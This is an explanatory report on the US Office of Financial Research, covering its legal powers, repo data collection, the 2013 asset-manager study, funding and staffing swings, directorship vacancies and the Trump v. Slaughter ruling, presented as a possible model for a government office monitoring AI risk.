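# The Office of Financial Research as a Model for a Government Office Monitoring AI Risk

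## What the Office of Financial Research is and what the law lets it do

The Office of Financial Research (OFR) is a small office in the US Treasury that collects financial data and studies systemic risk, the risk that trouble in some firms or markets spreads and disrupts the whole financial system. Congress created it in July 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis of 2007–09. The office supplies data and analysis to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of financial regulators set up by the same act. The OFR is a possible model for a government office monitoring AI risk because it can compel private companies to hand over information but does not regulate anyone's conduct.

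### The data gap in the crisis

In September 2008, officials had to decide quickly whether to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers from bankruptcy. They let it fail, partly because the Treasury believed other firms had known of Lehman's problems for months and had had time to limit their exposure. *The National Institute of Finance*, Mendelowitz and Liechty's (2010) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, recounts that within a day a $64.8 billion money market fund could no longer support a price of one dollar a share because of its exposure to Lehman, that investors rushed to withdraw money from the $3.5 trillion money market fund industry, and that the $2.2 trillion market in commercial paper, a form of short-term corporate borrowing, froze.

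Around the same time, the Treasury Secretary first learned how much trouble the insurer AIG was in. AIG had written $441 billion of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a debt isn't repaid, on mortgage securities that were losing value. Officials could not work out which other firms would fail if AIG failed. The government eventually committed almost $200 billion in capital to the company.

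Mendelowitz and Liechty were campaigning for a new data agency, so they had a reason to blame missing data. They conceded that it was an open question whether the government could have foreseen the fallout from Lehman's collapse. Their narrower claim, that nobody in government had a record of who owed what to whom, is harder to dispute. *Resurrecting the OFR*, by the law professor Hilary Allen, explains that supervisors looked at banks regularly but knew much less about other financial institutions, or about the contracts through which one firm's default would hit the next. The Office of Financial Research's *2012 Annual Report* adds that the data regulators did have were often too aggregated, too narrow or too old. Even for the big banks, the Treasury could not judge on its own whether they had enough capital. It gave them a few scenarios and had them calculate the results with their own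 models.

Mendelowitz and Liechty argued for a permanent office, rather than data requests when trouble starts, because the next crisis will probably have a different cause from the last. Once it begins, they argued, there is no time to collect new data or build the tools to analyze it, so officials will have to use what they already have.

### Who decides and who informs

The two witnesses wanted an independent National Institute of Finance, with one center for data and another for research, funded by a fee on reporting firms and with no regulatory power except over data. The House had already passed a bill creating a council of regulators, but that council would have had no permanent staff and no specific authority to collect system-wide data. In its report on the Senate bill, *The Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010), the Senate Banking Committee kept most of the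 Institute's design, including the two centers, but put the new office inside the Treasury. The committee still expected the office's structure and funding to yield objective assessments of risk.

The FSOC makes the decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) lists ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the council; the heads of eight federal financial regulators; and an independent insurance expert. They can place a large financial firm that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if two-thirds of them, including the Secretary, vote to do so. They can also recommend new rules to a member agency, meaning a regulator with a seat on the council, such as the Federal Reserve or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The OFR's director is one of five nonvoting members.

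Separating the analysts from the regulators had two purposes. No single regulator had authority to examine the whole financial system, so an office with no sector of its own could cover the gaps between regulators. And, as Mendelowitz and Liechty pointed out, an office that regulates nothing never has to judge its own rules.

### The director and the Treasury Secretary

Under section 5342 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Office of Financial Research established*, the President appoints the director with the Senate's consent for a six-year term. A director whose term has ended may stay until a successor takes over. The director may not head a financial regulator at the same time. Staff pay need not follow the ordinary civil service scale, which matters because the office competes with banks for analysts.

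The director's six-year term is longer than a presidential term, but as the Congressional Research Service notes, Congress did not add the "for cause" protection that some regulators have, so a President can dismiss the director without giving a reason. The same act gave that protection to the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2020.

The law is less clear about how far the director answers to the Treasury Secretary. The director has "sole discretion" over how to carry out the office's duties, and need only consult the Secretary, who chairs the FSOC, on the budget, the number of staff and their pay. But the U.S. Code's *Council authority* makes it the FSOC's duty to "provide direction to" the OFR and to request data and analyses from it. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?*, a short explainer, describes the director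 as reporting to the Secretary.

American Banker's *OFR Will Do Better Work If the Treasury Isn't Its Boss* argued early on that the OFR would probably lose if it wanted to restrain a product that the administration thought good for growth, because a cabinet member is there to advance the administration's priorities. The first Trump administration later gave the FSOC and the Secretary more say over the office's agenda. In Brookings' *Don't dismantle the post-crisis early warning system*, Greg Feldberg, a former OFR research official, opposed the change but granted that it could be reconciled with the letter of the law. The text supports this reading, because "sole discretion" is weak protection when the council may give directions and the President may dismiss the director.

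### Powers to collect data

Congress divided the OFR's work between two units in section 5344 of the U.S. Code (*Organizational structure; responsibilities of primary programmatic units*). The Research and Analysis Center develops measures of systemic risk, reports changes in that risk to the FSOC and Congress, evaluates stress tests (exercises that estimate how firms would fare in a bad economy) and investigates market failures. It may make recommendations to the FSOC based on those investigations. The Data Center collects and checks data from regulators, commercial vendors, public sources and financial companies.

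The Data Center can require periodic or other reports from any financial company to assess whether the company, or an activity or market it takes part in, threatens financial stability. The FSOC can decide to use this power, and so can the director after consulting the FSOC. "Financial company" includes banks, insurers and firms engaged mainly in financial activities, so the Data Center can require reports from a hedge fund even though no bank supervisor oversees it.

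The office must collect transaction data and position data. Section 5341 of the U.S. Code defines transaction data as data that describe a financial contract in enough detail to show what each side owes the other and to let an outsider value it. Position data cover what a company holds or owes on its balance sheet, including the identity of its counterparties (the firms on the other side of its contracts) and the company's own valuation. These are roughly the records that officials lacked for Lehman and AIG. Congress used the word "shall" but set no deadline, leaving the schedule to the director in consultation with the FSOC. The office did not start collecting data on centrally cleared repo (short-term loans secured by securities) until 2019.

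Before it demands a report from a regulated company, the OFR must coordinate with the company's regulator and rely on data the regulator already has "whenever possible." This rule spares companies from filing the same figures twice, but it also makes the OFR dependent on regulators' cooperation. The FSOC may request data from its member agencies, and Congress authorized those agencies to submit it notwithstanding any other law. Congress did not require them to do so, however, and the OFR cannot force a regulator to share its data.

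The OFR can subpoena a company, which means issuing a legally binding order to hand over information. Section 5343 of the U.S. Code, *Purpose and duties of the Office*, requires the director to first find in writing that the office needs the data for its statutory functions and has coordinated with the company's main regulator. The director can then sign the subpoena without a judge's approval or a council vote. If the company refuses, a federal district court can order it to comply and can punish further refusal as contempt. This power is strong on paper but narrow, because it covers only the production of data. These sections don't authorize the OFR to inspect a firm's offices or examine its books on site. When the FSOC cannot tell from reports and public information whether an American nonbank firm is dangerous, it may ask the Federal Reserve to examine the firm.

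### Data standards

The OFR may issue regulations only about data. It can use them to standardize the types and formats of data that regulators collect for the FSOC, since two regulators that record the same loan in different formats cannot easily combine their files.

Member agencies are supposed to put these standards into effect themselves. If one has not done so three years after the OFR publishes the final regulation, the OFR may, after consulting the FSOC's chairperson, apply the standard directly to the companies that agency oversees. This is the closest the office comes to overriding a regulator, but Congress limited the power by requiring the long wait and by preserving the agency's independent authority to collect data for its own purposes in whatever format it likes, so a company could end up reporting in two formats.

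### Confidentiality and the revolving door

The OFR, the FSOC and the member agencies must keep what companies submit confidential, because position data would show a firm's rivals what it is betting on. A company does not lose privilege over a document by submitting it, and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, still apply. The OFR may share data with the FSOC and member agencies, which must guard the data at least as securely as the OFR does and may not pass them on without the FSOC's permission. The OFR must also publish reference databases of companies and financial instruments, and it must give some data to industry and the public for research, provided that business secrets stay protected.

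Secrets could also leak through staff. Congress told the Treasury Secretary to issue regulations that bar the director, and any employee who has seen transaction data, position data or other confidential business information, from working for or advising a financial company for one year. The ban covers every financial company, whether or not it reports to the OFR. The year runs from the employee's last access to the data, not from departure, so an analyst who moves to duties without such access and leaves a year later can join a bank immediately.

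### Who pays

Unlike most Treasury offices, which depend on yearly appropriations from Congress, the OFR is funded by an assessment, a compulsory fee on large financial companies. The Federal Reserve paid the office's costs for the first two years. The Secretary sets the fee schedule by regulation, with the FSOC's approval, and the fees must equal the office's total expenses. The money goes into a separate Financial Research Fund and stays available until the office spends it. Congress specified that the fund's money does not count as government funds or appropriated money, and exempted it from apportionment, the process by which the White House budget office releases agencies' money in installments.

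Far fewer firms pay the fee than can be required to report. Congress first charged it to bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $50 billion in assets and to nonbank firms under Federal Reserve supervision. A 2018 law raised the bank threshold to $250 billion, according to a note printed beside *Transition oversight* in the U.S. Code. The FSOC has had no nonbank firm under that supervision since 2018, so the largest banks pay the whole cost of monitoring the financial system, even though much of what is hard to see in it lies outside those banks.

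Allen (2020), in *Resurrecting the Office of Financial Research*, judged this funding arrangement adequate. It is an adequate way to raise money, and it frees the office from the yearly vote in Congress. But it does little to make the office independent of the Treasury, because the Secretary sets the fees and must be consulted on the budget. The office's budget and staff have swung widely from one administration to the next.

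### The testimony clause

Each year the director must testify before the Senate Banking Committee and the House Financial Services Committee on the office's work and on emerging threats to financial stability. No officer or agency of the United States may require the director to submit this or any other testimony to Congress for approval, comment or review beforehand, although executive branch officials commonly have to clear theirs. In exchange, the director must state that the views are the director's own and not necessarily the President's. The director may also send Congress extra reports on financial stability at any time, and needs only to notify the FSOC.

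This is the strongest guarantee of free speech in the statute, but it covers only testimony. Congress attached no such ban to the OFR's research papers or to the annual report it must deliver within 120 days of the end of each fiscal year. Even for testimony, a director can voluntarily show the Secretary a draft to keep him happy, and one who speaks freely can be dismissed the next day. The clause also depends on a committee holding a hearing, and the Congressional Research Service found that Congress rarely asked the director to testify between 2011 and 2024.

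### What the office cannot do

The OFR cannot tell a bank how much capital to hold, which is up to the Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators. It also cannot fine a hedge fund for borrowing too much or order it to sell anything. It can subpoena information, and a court can penalize a firm that defies the subpoena, but the OFR has no power to penalize a firm for the risks it finds this way.

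The office also cannot make anyone act on a warning. An alarming finding goes to the FSOC, where the office's director has no vote. If the council agrees with the finding, it can in most cases only recommend that the responsible regulator act, and the regulator may decline. Where no regulator has the authority, the council can ask Congress for a law. In its first 15 years, the FSOC used its formal procedure for recommending new rules to a regulator once, in 2012, to press for changes to money market funds, which investors had fled after Lehman's collapse. The SEC later tightened its rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, the push reportedly came from the SEC's own chair, who could not get a majority of the commissioners to vote for the reforms.

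## How the office gets data from companies and turns it into warnings

The OFR's most important data project concerns repo, which dealers and hedge funds use to raise cash. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 partly because repo lenders pulled out, and regulators could see only parts of the market. The OFR pointed out this gap in its first annual report, in 2012. In May 2024, almost fourteen years after Congress created the office, it adopted a rule to fill the last part of the gap.

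### How a repo loan works

Suppose a hedge fund owns Treasury bonds worth $100 million. It sells them to a dealer for $98 million and agrees to buy them back the next day for $98,013,611, which is the $98 million plus one day's interest at an annual rate of 5 percent. In effect, the dealer has lent $98 million overnight and holds $100 million of bonds as security. The $2 million difference, called the haircut, protects the dealer if the fund defaults and the bonds have lost value.

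The haircut also limits how much the fund can borrow. Here, $2 million of the fund's own money supports $100 million of bonds. If the bonds fall by 1 percent, the fund loses half of its $2 million, and the dealer may demand more collateral or refuse to renew the loan. The fund may then have to sell bonds, which pushes prices down and puts other borrowers in the same trouble.

Each dealer sees only its own loans. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which failed in 1998, had repo deals with 75 counterparties. Many of them reportedly did not know how much it owed in total, according to the Office of Financial Research's final rule, *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024). A regulator with a record of every loan could have added them up.

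### The slow start

The American repo market has four segments, because a loan can be either centrally cleared or not, and either tri-party or bilateral. In a centrally cleared loan, a clearing house stands between the two sides and bears the risk that one defaults. A custodian holds the collateral in a tri-party loan, while the two sides of a bilateral loan settle directly. Brookings cites recent Federal Reserve estimates of about $12 trillion for the whole market and $4.6 trillion for the non-centrally cleared bilateral segment.

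That segment is the hardest to see because no clearing house or custodian has a central record of the loans. It is also where hedge funds do most of their repo borrowing, often against collateral riskier than Treasuries. Its size was uncertain too. *The OFR's New Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo* (2024), a fact sheet from the office, gave an estimate of $2 trillion for the end of 2022, less than half the figure that Brookings cites.

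The office began with voluntary trial collections, which it ran with the Federal Reserve in 2015. Nine bank holding companies supplied repo data, and seven agents supplied data on securities lending, a closely related market. Feldberg (2020) recounts in *Fixing financial data to assess systemic risk* that the two agencies meant these trials to lead to permanent collections. Instead they dropped securities lending and narrowed the repo project to centrally cleared loans, because they could get data on those from a single company, the clearing house. The office proposed a rule to collect this data in July 2018, finished it in February 2019 and began receiving data later that year. This was its first compulsory collection from the private sector.

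Feldberg blamed the delays on weak support from the Treasury, resistance from industry and some member agencies, and budget cuts under the first Trump administration. He is a former OFR official, so his account may favor the office. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the OFR was also short of experienced staff. The office's outside advisers said that an economist with a doctorate who earned about $200,000 at the Federal Reserve would earn less than $120,000 at the OFR.

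The OFR spent most of the wait building up the office, running trials and waiting for other agencies to back a wider data collection. Formal rulemaking took less than two years in total, with seven months from proposal to final rule for centrally cleared repo and sixteen months for the bilateral segment.

Two shocks revived the project. Repo rates jumped in September 2019, and in March 2020 investors sold Treasuries so fast that the stress spread to repo. In both cases, regulators could not see much of the borrowing. In February 2022 the FSOC supported a recommendation that the OFR seek better data on bilateral repo. Nine dealers volunteered for a new trial that year, and the office proposed a mandatory collection in January 2023.

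### The 2024 rule

Brokers and dealers must report if their borrowing and guarantees in the segment averaged at least $10 billion a day over the previous quarter. Other financial companies, such as hedge fund managers, must report if they have or manage more than $1 billion in assets and their borrowing and guarantees reach the same $10 billion average. Their deals with brokers and dealers do not count toward the $10 billion, which limits double reporting.

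By 11 a.m. each business day, a reporting company must send the OFR a file with 32 fields for every loan that was open on the previous business day. For the loan described above, the dealer's entries would include these:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cash lender and cash borrower | Names and identification codes of the dealer and the fund |
| Start date and end date | Today and tomorrow |
| Cash paid at the start | $98,000,000 |
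| Cash due at the end | $98,013,611 |
| Interest rate | 5 percent |
| Security identifier | The code of the Treasury bond |
| Value of the securities at the start | $100,000,000 |
| Haircut | $2,000,000 |

Other fields record the time of the trade, the trading platform and whether the reporting company guaranteed the loan. With these records, the OFR can total one fund's borrowing across all reporting dealers, or see which bonds many borrowers would have to sell at the same time.

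Most of the more than 30 comment letters supported the collection. Some companies wanted to report only loans backed by Treasuries and to leave out loans between affiliates. The Office of Financial Research refused, because risky collateral and movements of cash within a financial group were part of what it wanted to see. But it dropped a field on netting, which means offsetting what two firms owe each other across different products, after companies objected that they do not record it trade by trade. It also gave companies more time. It estimated that ongoing reporting would take each company three hours a day, at a cost of about $99,000 a year.

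Dealers had to comply by December 2024. The Office of Financial Research moved the deadline for the other companies from April 1 to June 30, 2025. Three days before the new deadline, it announced a limited waiver for some of those companies, according to its *Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Data* page.

The rule still leaves gaps. U.S. branches of foreign banks do not have to report, so the office sees their loans only when the other party reports them. The office also conceded that exposures far below $10 billion can do damage. The money market fund that failed after Lehman's collapse held only $785 million of Lehman's debt.

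The long delay also reduced what the rule would capture. In December 2023 the SEC decided to require central clearing for most repo backed by Treasuries, with a deadline then set for June 2026. The OFR expected this to shrink the bilateral segment from $2.3 trillion, its estimate for late 2021, to between $300 billion and $600 billion. It also expected the number of reporting companies to fall from about 40 to between 6 and 15, and the share of the segment they cover to fall from more than 90 percent to between 56 and 75 percent. The office argued that the data would still be worth collecting because the remaining loans would involve the weakest collateral and the riskiest borrowers. That is a sound reason to continue, but the office will have had only a short time to observe the segment at full size.

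As of December 2020, Feldberg wrote, the OFR had never used its subpoena power to get data from a financial company. Its later repo work relied on volunteers and then on a regulation, which is better suited than a subpoena to collecting the same data every day.

### What the data is used for

The most widely used product of the repo collections is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), an interest rate that measures the average cost of borrowing cash overnight against Treasuries. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it from the OFR's data on centrally cleared repo and data from other sources. Lenders use SOFR to set payments on loans and other contracts. It replaced LIBOR, a benchmark that lost credibility after banks manipulated it.

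The office also helped create the legal entity identifier, a unique code for each company that takes part in financial transactions. Lehman's failure showed the need for one, because other firms had trouble identifying which of their contracts were with Lehman companies. An OFR official became chair of the international committee overseeing the system in January 2013, and by 2020 more than 1.7 million companies had a code. Feldberg called the project the office's biggest success. But by then the OFR had not used its power to make the code a general standard, and several regulators preferred their own identifiers. The 2024 repo rule requires each party's name as well as its code because some parties still don't have one.

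Sharing data between agencies has been slow too. Reuters reported that the OFR needed nearly two years to get repo data from the Federal Reserve, which wanted assurance that the data would be secure. The office negotiated for several years to get data from the Fed's bank stress tests, even though Congress had told it to evaluate those tests. By 2020 the office had signed more than 50 agreements with other authorities and data providers.

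Two newer tools make shared data easier to use. In July 2023 the OFR launched the Joint Analysis Data Environment (JADE), a cloud platform where FSOC member agencies can analyze risks together. A year later it opened the Hedge Fund Monitor, a public website with aggregated figures on hedge funds' borrowing, exposures and performance. The figures come from the SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Federal Reserve and the clearing house. The office does not publish individual firms' positions.

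Neither tool existed in March 2020. Feldberg described how officials could not tell who was selling billions of dollars of Treasuries or who had borrowed too much through repo. Banks did not report their Treasury trades, and there was little data on hedge funds. The Federal Reserve calmed the markets with huge lending programs and a promise to buy corporate bonds, which it had never done before. Feldberg thought that better information might have allowed a more targeted response. The 2024 rule addresses his main complaint about repo. Securities lending had produced about two-fifths of AIG's losses before its 2008 rescue, but the OFR never revived its own data collection on it. It left that market to the SEC, which adopted reporting rules in 2023.

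### The 2013 study of asset managers

The OFR's first big attempt to turn data into a warning went badly. The FSOC wanted to know whether asset managers, which invest money for pension funds and households, could endanger the financial system. It asked the OFR for data and analysis to help it decide whether and how to consider such firms for Federal Reserve supervision and stricter rules. Such oversight could have been costly for companies like BlackRock and Fidelity.

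The Office of Financial Research answered in September 2013 with *Asset Management and Financial Stability*. It used regulatory filings, commercial databases, academic papers and interviews with asset managers. The method was mostly descriptive. The office listed what asset managers do, asked how each activity could go wrong, and traced how losses might spread.

It identified four weaknesses:

- Managers may crowd into the same risky assets in search of higher returns.
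- Investors may rush to withdraw from a fund because those who leave first get the best price.
- Borrowing and derivatives can magnify losses. One Oppenheimer bond fund lost roughly 80 percent of its value in 2008, mainly through derivatives tied to commercial mortgages.
- Trouble at a large firm could spread across all the funds it manages.

Losses could then reach the firm's lenders and trading partners, or force sales that lower prices for everyone. The office admitted it lacked the data to judge the size of these dangers. It knew little about separate accounts, which managers run for single large clients and which held about 40 percent or more of the industry's assets. It mostly left out hedge funds because regulators had only just begun to collect data on them.

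The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, demanded that the office withdraw the study. Its letter to the SEC, *Public Feedback on OFR Study on Asset Management Issues* (2013), argued that the OFR had assumed that asset managers were dangerous and then looked for ways they might be. The letter also listed errors. The OFR had put the U.S. industry at $53 trillion, but that figure included money managed for foreign clients and counted some assets twice; the association thought $28 trillion more plausible. Two of the academic papers the OFR cited on crowding had found little of it among mutual funds.

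The association was defending its members from regulation, but these were serious mistakes for an office whose purpose is good data. Readers with less at stake also found faults. The Mercatus Center's *Office of Financial Research Study Titled “Asset Management and Financial Stability”* called the analysis incomplete and partly flawed, and noted that the OFR had not asked whether Federal Reserve supervision might itself make the system less stable. It acknowledged that the OFR had presented many of its conclusions as tentative.

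The SEC, the industry's main regulator, thought that an early draft exaggerated the risks and that the people working on the study did not understand funds, according to Reuters' *SEC sees flaws in new Treasury asset manager report* (2013). But SEC economists had not answered invitations to the early meetings, partly because the agency was short of resources and doubted the OFR's experience, people familiar with the matter told Reuters for a later article. The OFR had so few market specialists that it borrowed one from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. When drafts circulated, SEC lawyers tried to edit them, and the OFR shortened the study and softened its tone. The SEC then took the unusual step of inviting public comments on another agency's work.

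Richard Berner, the OFR's director, replied that the SEC had been involved "from beginning to end" and that its "fingerprints are on the report as well." The SEC's chair agreed that her agency had shared its expertise but said the study was the OFR's. Senator Jack Reed, who had drafted the law's language on the OFR, said the office had "to raise its game." The study's most durable point was about missing data. CSFME, a research group that follows securities lending, emphasized that point in its commentary.

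In July 2014 the FSOC told its staff to focus on products and activities across the industry, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting July 31, 2014* (2014). FA Magazine's *Hedge Fund Leverage Faces New Scrutiny by Top U.S. Regulator* reported that the council had given up on singling out individual asset managers after pressure from the industry and Congress. The new approach matched the OFR's earlier proposal to analyze activities rather than firms, but the political pressure makes it hard to credit the study with the change.

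The trade association had written that investors do not withdraw heavily from stock and bond funds in a crisis, but in March 2020 they pulled large sums out of corporate bond funds. It is less clear whether these withdrawals moved prices. Collins and Antoniewicz, writing for the association, found that in the first three weeks of the month core bond funds sold, on net, only $8 billion of their $780 billion in investment-grade corporate bonds. This is evidence against a mass sell-off by those funds, but not by riskier ones. The Federal Reserve also stepped in before anyone could see how far the withdrawals would go. The OFR was right to worry about withdrawals, but its claim that they could spread a crisis remains unproven.

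### The annual reports before two crises

The Office of Financial Research's annual reports rated overall risks as "medium" or "moderate" every year from 2016 to 2019, according to the summaries in its *Press Releases*. The last of these reports came out in December 2019, three months before the Treasury market seized up.

The office had noticed, to some extent, the weaknesses that the pandemic exposed. Its 2013 annual report listed markets for loans against securities among the main threats, and the office had been asking for repo data since 2012. But it still rated the overall risk as moderate after repo rates jumped in September 2019, and by then it had set aside the data collection that would have covered most of hedge funds' repo borrowing. In November 2020 it acknowledged that the turmoil had revealed the limits of conventional market monitoring.

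The office did better before the bank failures of March 2023, though not by much. In January 2023 it said that threats were "elevated" because of inflation, tighter credit and geopolitical uncertainty. Two months later Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, after higher interest rates had cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Signature Bank failed two days later. The OFR had identified the right pressure and had named rising interest rates as a threat as early as 2013. But its headline warning did not point to a particular kind of bank, so a supervisor could not have used it to decide which bank to examine. This is only a rough test, because a full report can contain sharper warnings than its headline.

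Neither warning led the FSOC to use its formal procedure for recommending new rules. Individual regulators may have responded in less visible ways. The largest change to the repo market, the SEC's central clearing requirement, came almost four years after the turmoil of March 2020.

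## Keeping the office funded, staffed and free to speak

Congress tried to make the OFR objective by giving it its own income, a director with a six-year term, and the right to testify without prior review. These protections have worked unevenly. No bill to end the office's funding has become law, but the Treasury has shrunk the office twice, and the office has had no Senate-confirmed director for about half of its existence.

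### Budget and staff

The OFR's spending fell from $94.9 million in fiscal 2016 to $75.9 million in fiscal 2018, according to its *OFR Annual Report to Congress* (2018). During fiscal 2018, which ended on September 30, the office went from 210 employees to 152 through ordinary departures, buyouts, early retirement and layoffs. It eliminated about 40 more positions in October.

The office grew again under President Biden. The Treasury Department planned for 231 posts and a budget of $124.6 million in fiscal 2025, with climate risk and digital assets among the research priorities. The office then shrank under the second Trump administration, from 205 employees in January 2025 to 109 by the end of September, according to annual report figures cited in Kutler's *U.S. Treasury’s Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (2026). Thirty percent of the staff had accepted deferred resignation, which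 gave them several months of paid leave before they left the government.

| Fiscal year | Spending ($ million) | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 94.9 | 208 |
| 2017 | 92.9 | 210 at year end |
| 2018 | 75.9 | 152 at year end |
| 2021 | 70.5 | 111 |
| 2022 | 76.7 | 119 |
| 2023 | 98.9 | 134 |
| 2024 | 119.1 | 162 |
| 2025 | 100.5 | 189 |
| 2026 (planned) | 85.5 | 72 |
| 2027 (planned) | 62.0 | 72 |

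The figures from 2021 onward come from the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. Staff are counted in full-time equivalents, which measure paid time over the whole year, so the 189 for fiscal 2025 does not show that the number of employees fell by almost half that year. Spending drops more slowly than staff in 2026 because the office budgeted about $23.5 million for one-time layoff costs such as severance and unused leave.

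The target of 72 consists of 70 OFR employees and two Treasury lawyers, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification FY 2026*. The Data Center would shrink from 29 posts to 10, the Technology Center from 68 to 22, and the research staff from 40 to 24. The office also shut down JADE, its shared data platform.

On March 2, 2026, the Treasury notified staff of layoffs that would take effect by mid-May, as Government Executive reported in *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). Lawsuits had delayed the layoffs several times, but by then the administration was free to proceed. The budget request for fiscal 2027 describes the office as "completing" the reduction. However, 72 is the planned staffing level, not a count of who remained after May, and the Congressional Research Service cautions that the OFR's actual staffing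 has usually differed from its plans.

### Why the fee did not protect the office

By law the director sets the OFR's budget after consulting the Treasury Secretary, but in practice the Treasury has had more control. In May 2017, while the first director, Richard Berner, was still in office, the Treasury released a budget that cut the OFR's funding by 25 percent, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The plan was to reduce the staff to about 139.

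Berner left at the end of that year. Kenneth Phelan, the Treasury's chief risk officer, became acting director and kept his Treasury job, so the Secretary was consulting his own subordinate. The office laid off 40 people in August 2018, according to Competition Policy International's *US Trump administration shrinks finance watchdog*. PYMNTS's *Trump Administration Shrinks Finance Watchdog* cites a Treasury spokesman who said the aim was a more efficient organization with "a stronger workforce and culture." In 2026, managers again told employees that the Treasury's decision to cut the budget had made layoffs necessary.

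The office's size has changed with the Treasury Secretary. The Congressional Research Service found that the office grew under Timothy Geithner and Jacob Lew, shrank under Steven Mnuchin and grew again under Janet Yellen. Its fiscal 2024 budget was about twice its fiscal 2019 budget, not adjusted for inflation. Changes in the financial system can hardly explain swings that large.

The fee makes large banks pay for the office but doesn't guarantee it a minimum level of funding. Because the fees must match the office's expenses, the banks pay less when the Treasury plans a smaller office. The OFR collected $107.4 million from them in fiscal 2024 and expects to collect $52.0 million in fiscal 2027. Shrinking the office saves taxpayers nothing, and the office was not running out of money. It carried over $74.2 million at the end of fiscal 2025, though part of that was fees collected in advance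 for the following year.

The fee protected the OFR from opponents in Congress. They could not cut its budget in a yearly spending bill and had to change the law instead, which they failed to do. But the more effective threat came from the Treasury Department, where Congress had placed the office.

The OFR also depends on the Treasury for daily operations. In 2018 it was paying the department about $16 million a year, roughly a fifth of its spending, for services such as human resources, procurement and payroll. Its chief counsel reported to the Treasury's general counsel. Under the current reorganization, the Treasury will provide more of the office's support services, which may save money but will make it harder to run the office against the department's wishes.

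### Directors and acting directors

No director has completed a six-year term. Berner served from 2013 to 2017. President Trump nominated Dino Falaschetti in June 2018, and the Senate took a year to confirm him, according to the Office of Financial Research (2019). His term would have run until June 2025, but he left in February 2022, a year into the Biden administration. The Treasury gave no reason for his departure, according to Reg Report's *New, acting chief of Office of Financial Research tapped, replacing exiting director* (2022).

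James Martin, the deputy director for operations, became acting director. President Biden nominated Ron Borzekowski, who had worked at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Dodd Frank Update reported that Representative Patrick McHenry, a senior Republican on financial policy, objected that Borzekowski would bring that agency's "partisan, unaccountable nature" to the OFR. The Senate did not confirm him.

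By March 2026 Lincoln Foran was serving as director. He had only recently joined the office, and he first addressed the staff at a meeting, called with an hour's notice, where he announced the layoffs. Kutler wrote in April that the office had not had a confirmed director since 2022.

The six-year term was supposed to keep a director in office from one administration into the next. But a President who wants a compliant office can defeat that purpose by leaving the post vacant. Acting heads may be capable, as Martin's three years of running a growing office suggest, but they have no fixed term to rely on in a dispute with the Secretary.

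### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

An obvious remedy, letting the President dismiss the director only for a stated cause, is much harder after the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Congress had allowed the President to remove FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, saying her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

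On June 29, 2026, the Court held that the restriction violated the separation of powers. It reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the President, so he must be able to remove at will the officers who exercise that power for him. The FTC exercises it when it writes binding rules, investigates businesses and takes them to court. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction. Its 2020 ruling on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had removed the protection from an agency with a single director, and now commissions with several members have lost it too.

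The OFR's director had no such protection, so the ruling matters more for anyone designing a new office. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power and noted that not every office Congress creates has such power. It cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case that distinguished enforcing the law from investigating and informing, which Congress can assign to its own committees. Congress might therefore still be able to protect the head of an office that only studies risks and reports on them. But the OFR also issues binding rules on data and can subpoena companies, and a court would probably regard those powers as executive. Congress may have to choose between an office that can compel companies to report and one whose head the President cannot dismiss.

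The Court also left open whether the Federal Reserve is a special case. On the same day, it ruled in favor of a member of the Federal Reserve's board on the narrow procedural ground that the administration had not let her argue her case when the President fired her for cause (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

### Freedom to publish

In its budget request for fiscal 2019, the Office of Financial Research still described its mission as providing data and analysis for the FSOC "and public." During 2018, under Phelan, it "refocused its mission to primarily support" the FSOC and its member agencies. It abolished its external affairs office and worked with the council to check that proposed research topics and publications fit the new focus. The current mission statement does not mention the public.

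The change has a basis in the law, which created the OFR mainly to serve the council. But the Treasury Secretary sets the council's agenda, so a narrower mission gave the Secretary more influence over what the office studied. For example, the Biden administration made climate-related financial risk the first project on the JADE platform. The Congressional Research Service observes that the council has taken up the subject and dropped it under the last three Secretaries.

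Employees told Government Executive in 2026 that the administration had worked to limit the publication of data and written work. One said that officials "don't want those risks being pointed out." The employees spoke anonymously, and some were facing layoffs. The Treasury did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

The OFR has continued to publish warnings, however. Its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* said that hedge funds' borrowing had risen rapidly and that stock prices were high relative to earnings. A summary that followed in March 2026, *Calm Markets and Underlying Risks*, carried a notice that the views were the authors' own and not necessarily the Treasury's. These publications are evidence against a general ban on bad news, but they don't rule out that managers held back particular papers. An office can also stop publishing warnings because the analysts who would have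 written them have left.

The director's protected testimony has helped little. By late 2018, OFR leaders had testified before Congress only five times, with Berner testifying four of those times.

### Attempts to abolish the office

In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the Financial CHOICE Act, a broad rollback of Dodd-Frank that would have abolished the OFR, but the Senate never passed it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has introduced bills to eliminate the office, but none has become law.

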